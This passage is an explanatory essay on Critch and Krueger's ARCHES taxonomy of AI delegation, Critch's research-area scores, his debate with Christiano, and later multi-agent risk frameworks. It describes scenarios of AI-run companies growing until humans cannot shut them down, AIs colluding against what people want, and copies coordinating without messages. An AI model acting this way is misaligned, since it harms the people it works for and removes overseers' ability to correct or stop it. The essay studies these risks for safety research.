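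Hanson had already explained why software minds would multiply, using the example of an uploaded lawyer who can pay for each new copy out of that copy's earnings. Critch and Krueger described how the number of people in charge might also grow.

Their thesis describes today's AI well. Companies sell access to the same model to millions of customers, and rivals usually catch up within months. The thesis is less likely to hold for an AI that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because the owner could refuse to sell copies and stop rivals from building their own. The incentives to share or copy the AI would still exist, but nobody could act on them.

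If the thesis is right, research that makes AI serve individuals better can also make the world more dangerous. Several companies might release AIs that work well for their own customers before anyone has studied how those AIs affect one another. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on the simple case helps with the complicated one, but releasing products too early can make the complicated case harder to handle.

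### Research that can start now

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already connected worries about AI to experiments that researchers could run, but it did not consider cases with more than one stakeholder. For most of their research directions, Critch and Krueger name existing methods to build on, and they warn about possible side effects.

One research direction concerns when outsiders should be allowed to inspect a developer's work. Some American farm regulations apply only above a certain level of production or fuel storage, and a similar rule could apply to developers with enough computing power to build an AI that humanity could not stop. Researchers would first have to estimate how much computing power that takes. Critch and Krueger expected many developers to stay just below any published limit, as drivers do with speed limits, so regulators should account for this when setting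 it.

The focus on technical research also has a drawback. Critch and Krueger warn that alarmism, party politics or secrecy could ruin public discussion of AI risk, but they offer no technical research to address this. Their grid was designed to organise the work of computer scientists, so it is less useful to legislators.

### What the numbers leave out

The taxonomy does not account for how fast capabilities grow or how far one project leads another. Two rival companies that each own a powerful AI fall under multi/multi delegation whether one is a week or five years ahead. Bostrom thought the size of such a gap, compared with the length of takeoff, could determine whether one project ruled the world. ARCHES does discuss speed elsewhere. In one thought experiment, half of humanity becomes able to think a thousand times faster within ten years, and the economy pollutes the planet before anyone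 can adapt. But the classification would be the same if that change took a century.

The grid also ignores how much power each party has. Economists can correct for unequal shares by squaring each one, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If two companies each control half of the world's AI, the result is:

1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2

If one controls 99 per cent, it is:

1 ÷ (0.99² + 0.01²) = 1.02

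This second world has two stakeholders but is very close to having one. Critch and Krueger come close to making this point when they suggest a treaty against AI that would make one human group unstoppable by another, but they do not include relative power in the taxonomy.

A thousand copies of one model and a thousand AIs from rival developers both count as "many". The difference matters because copies may all make the same choice. Critch and Krueger compare this to a voter who wonders whether, if he stays home, many like-minded supporters will too. They suggest research on AIs that reason this way about their own copies. Such copies might coordinate without exchanging messages, which would be much harder for AIs with different designs.

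ARCHES also describes a future that fits none of the four cells in its grid, because no stakeholder ends up directing the economy. In this future, autonomous corporations replace every human institution and supply one another with raw materials, manufactured goods and finance. People lose their bargaining power because the machines no longer need to trade with them.

### Critch's "zero" labels and his scores

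In November 2020 Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how much they might help humanity survive. He kept the four kinds of delegation and added "zero/single" and "zero/multi", for scenarios with no humans and either one AI or many.

Critch labelled each area by the simplest arrangement it applies to, so "zero" means that researchers can do the work without considering any particular human. It does not mean that the AIs have escaped their owners. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, for example, trains several AIs to interact. He labelled it zero/multi, although he expected companies to use it for fleets of machines that they would own.

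His scores out of ten were as follows. A higher neglect score means that an area was getting too little attention.

| Research area | Label | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making agents) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
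| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Minimising side effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Interpretability (making AI's reasoning understandable) | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
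| Accountability in machine learning | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The average helpfulness score is 2 for areas with no stakeholder, 4.75 for those with one and 7 for those with many. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, so the averages summarise his opinion. Scores within single/single range from 1 to 8, so he also considered more than the number of people.

Critch rated interpretability highly partly because institutions that use a lot of AI might cooperate better if they could understand one another's systems. This reason involves many stakeholders, although he classified interpretability as a single-stakeholder area. He gave preference learning, which teaches AI what people want, a rating of 1 because he expected companies to use it mostly to design appealing products and advertisements. He thought progress in alignment would speed up deployment, leaving less time to negotiate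 treaties.

### Would aligned AIs make the other cells unnecessary?

About half of Critch's motivation for writing the post was his concern that aligning one AI with one stakeholder would not be enough. ARCHES had left that question open, with examples on both sides. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only fourteen years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, and engineers agreed on internet protocols without a formal hierarchy. The flash crash and the First World War, in which military technology outran the generals' understanding of how to use it, were less encouraging. Critch and Krueger presented their call to prepare for many stakeholders and many AIs as a value judgement.

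In a reply to Critch's post, Christiano wrote that aligned AIs could bargain on behalf of their owners. The best argument for this view is that all the owners want to avoid a catastrophe.

Suppose twenty people each own an AI-run mining company on the same river. Expanding earns a company's owner 10, but the pollution from each expansion costs each of the twenty owners 1. If all the companies expand, each owner ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, compared with 0 if none does. All twenty would therefore prefer a ban on expansion, and their AIs could negotiate one quickly and perhaps inspect one another's code to check that nobody was cheating.

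Some of Critch's own work supports this. In 2019 he showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. But Critch and Krueger worried that this kind of trust could exclude humans, whose minds can't be read like code.

Critch answered Christiano's general point in 2021 with stories about a "production web". In one, companies adopt AI managers because they make better business decisions, and firms that keep humans in charge fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and grow faster than regulators can follow. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down, and the companies keep using up resources that people need to live.

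No single company has to plan this. Critch called it a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that unfolds in much the same way whichever agents carry it out. In the river example, an owner gains 9 by expanding, no matter what the others do, so replacing one greedy manager with a careful one changes little. A ban has to cover all twenty companies and any founded later.

Christiano objected that the AIs in such a story were failing the people they worked for. An owner presumably cares more about surviving than about another year's profit, so an AI that helped poison her without warning her would not be aligned with her.

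This disagreement is partly about what alignment requires. An AI that only follows instructions could join the production web without disobeying anyone, if its owner had told it to maximise profit. An AI that served everything its owner cared about would warn her and look for a deal. If AIs are of the second kind, Christiano's argument is persuasive about disasters that would hurt all the owners.

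The taxonomy deals less well with people whom no AI represents. The mine owners' AIs might agree to pollute the river and buy their owners clean water from elsewhere. The villagers downstream would be affected but have no say in the negotiations, even if each AI served its owner perfectly.

Critch's case is also stronger on timing. A deal has to be reached before the damage becomes irreversible, and lawmakers can more easily demand what engineers have already shown to be possible. Critch thought it a "terrible idea" to leave questions about group decisions for future AIs to answer, because people who had not studied those questions could not check the answers. But if aligned AIs were available early and their owners were willing to listen, much of the technical work he wanted might be unnecessary.

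### Later classifications

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell instead sorted large-scale risks from AI mainly by who is responsible and what those people intended. One category is the diffusion of responsibility, in which many parties contribute to a harm and none is clearly in charge of preventing it. The others cover AI with larger or worse effects than its makers expected, wilful indifference, and criminals or states using AI as a weapon.

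This resembles a different part of ARCHES, a decision tree for catastrophes that begins with whether a single development team was primarily responsible. *TASRA* still uses a version of the distinction between one and many human actors, but it no longer defines its categories by the number of AI systems. One AI built by two careless companies and a thousand AIs built by a thousand careless companies could both fall under the diffusion of responsibility.

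*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, starts with the case of many AI agents. It divides their failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible goals fail to work together), conflict (their goals differ), and collusion (they cooperate in ways people don't want). Two robots that collide in their owner's warehouse have miscoordinated, while two armies' AIs might end up in conflict.

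In this scheme, the number of stakeholders matters mainly because it affects the agents' goals, and one cannot infer that number from the type of failure. For example, two AIs owned by one company could come into conflict if training had given them different aims, and AIs owned by rival companies could collude to raise prices.

Official guidance has also begun to cover groups of agents. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents, including systems in which several agents work together. It recommends that organisations keep humans accountable and divide responsibilities clearly among those involved. However, it does not sort systems by how many parties give the agents instructions, which can differ from how many share responsibility. For example, a company and its software supplier can share responsibility for an agent that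 takes instructions from only one of them.
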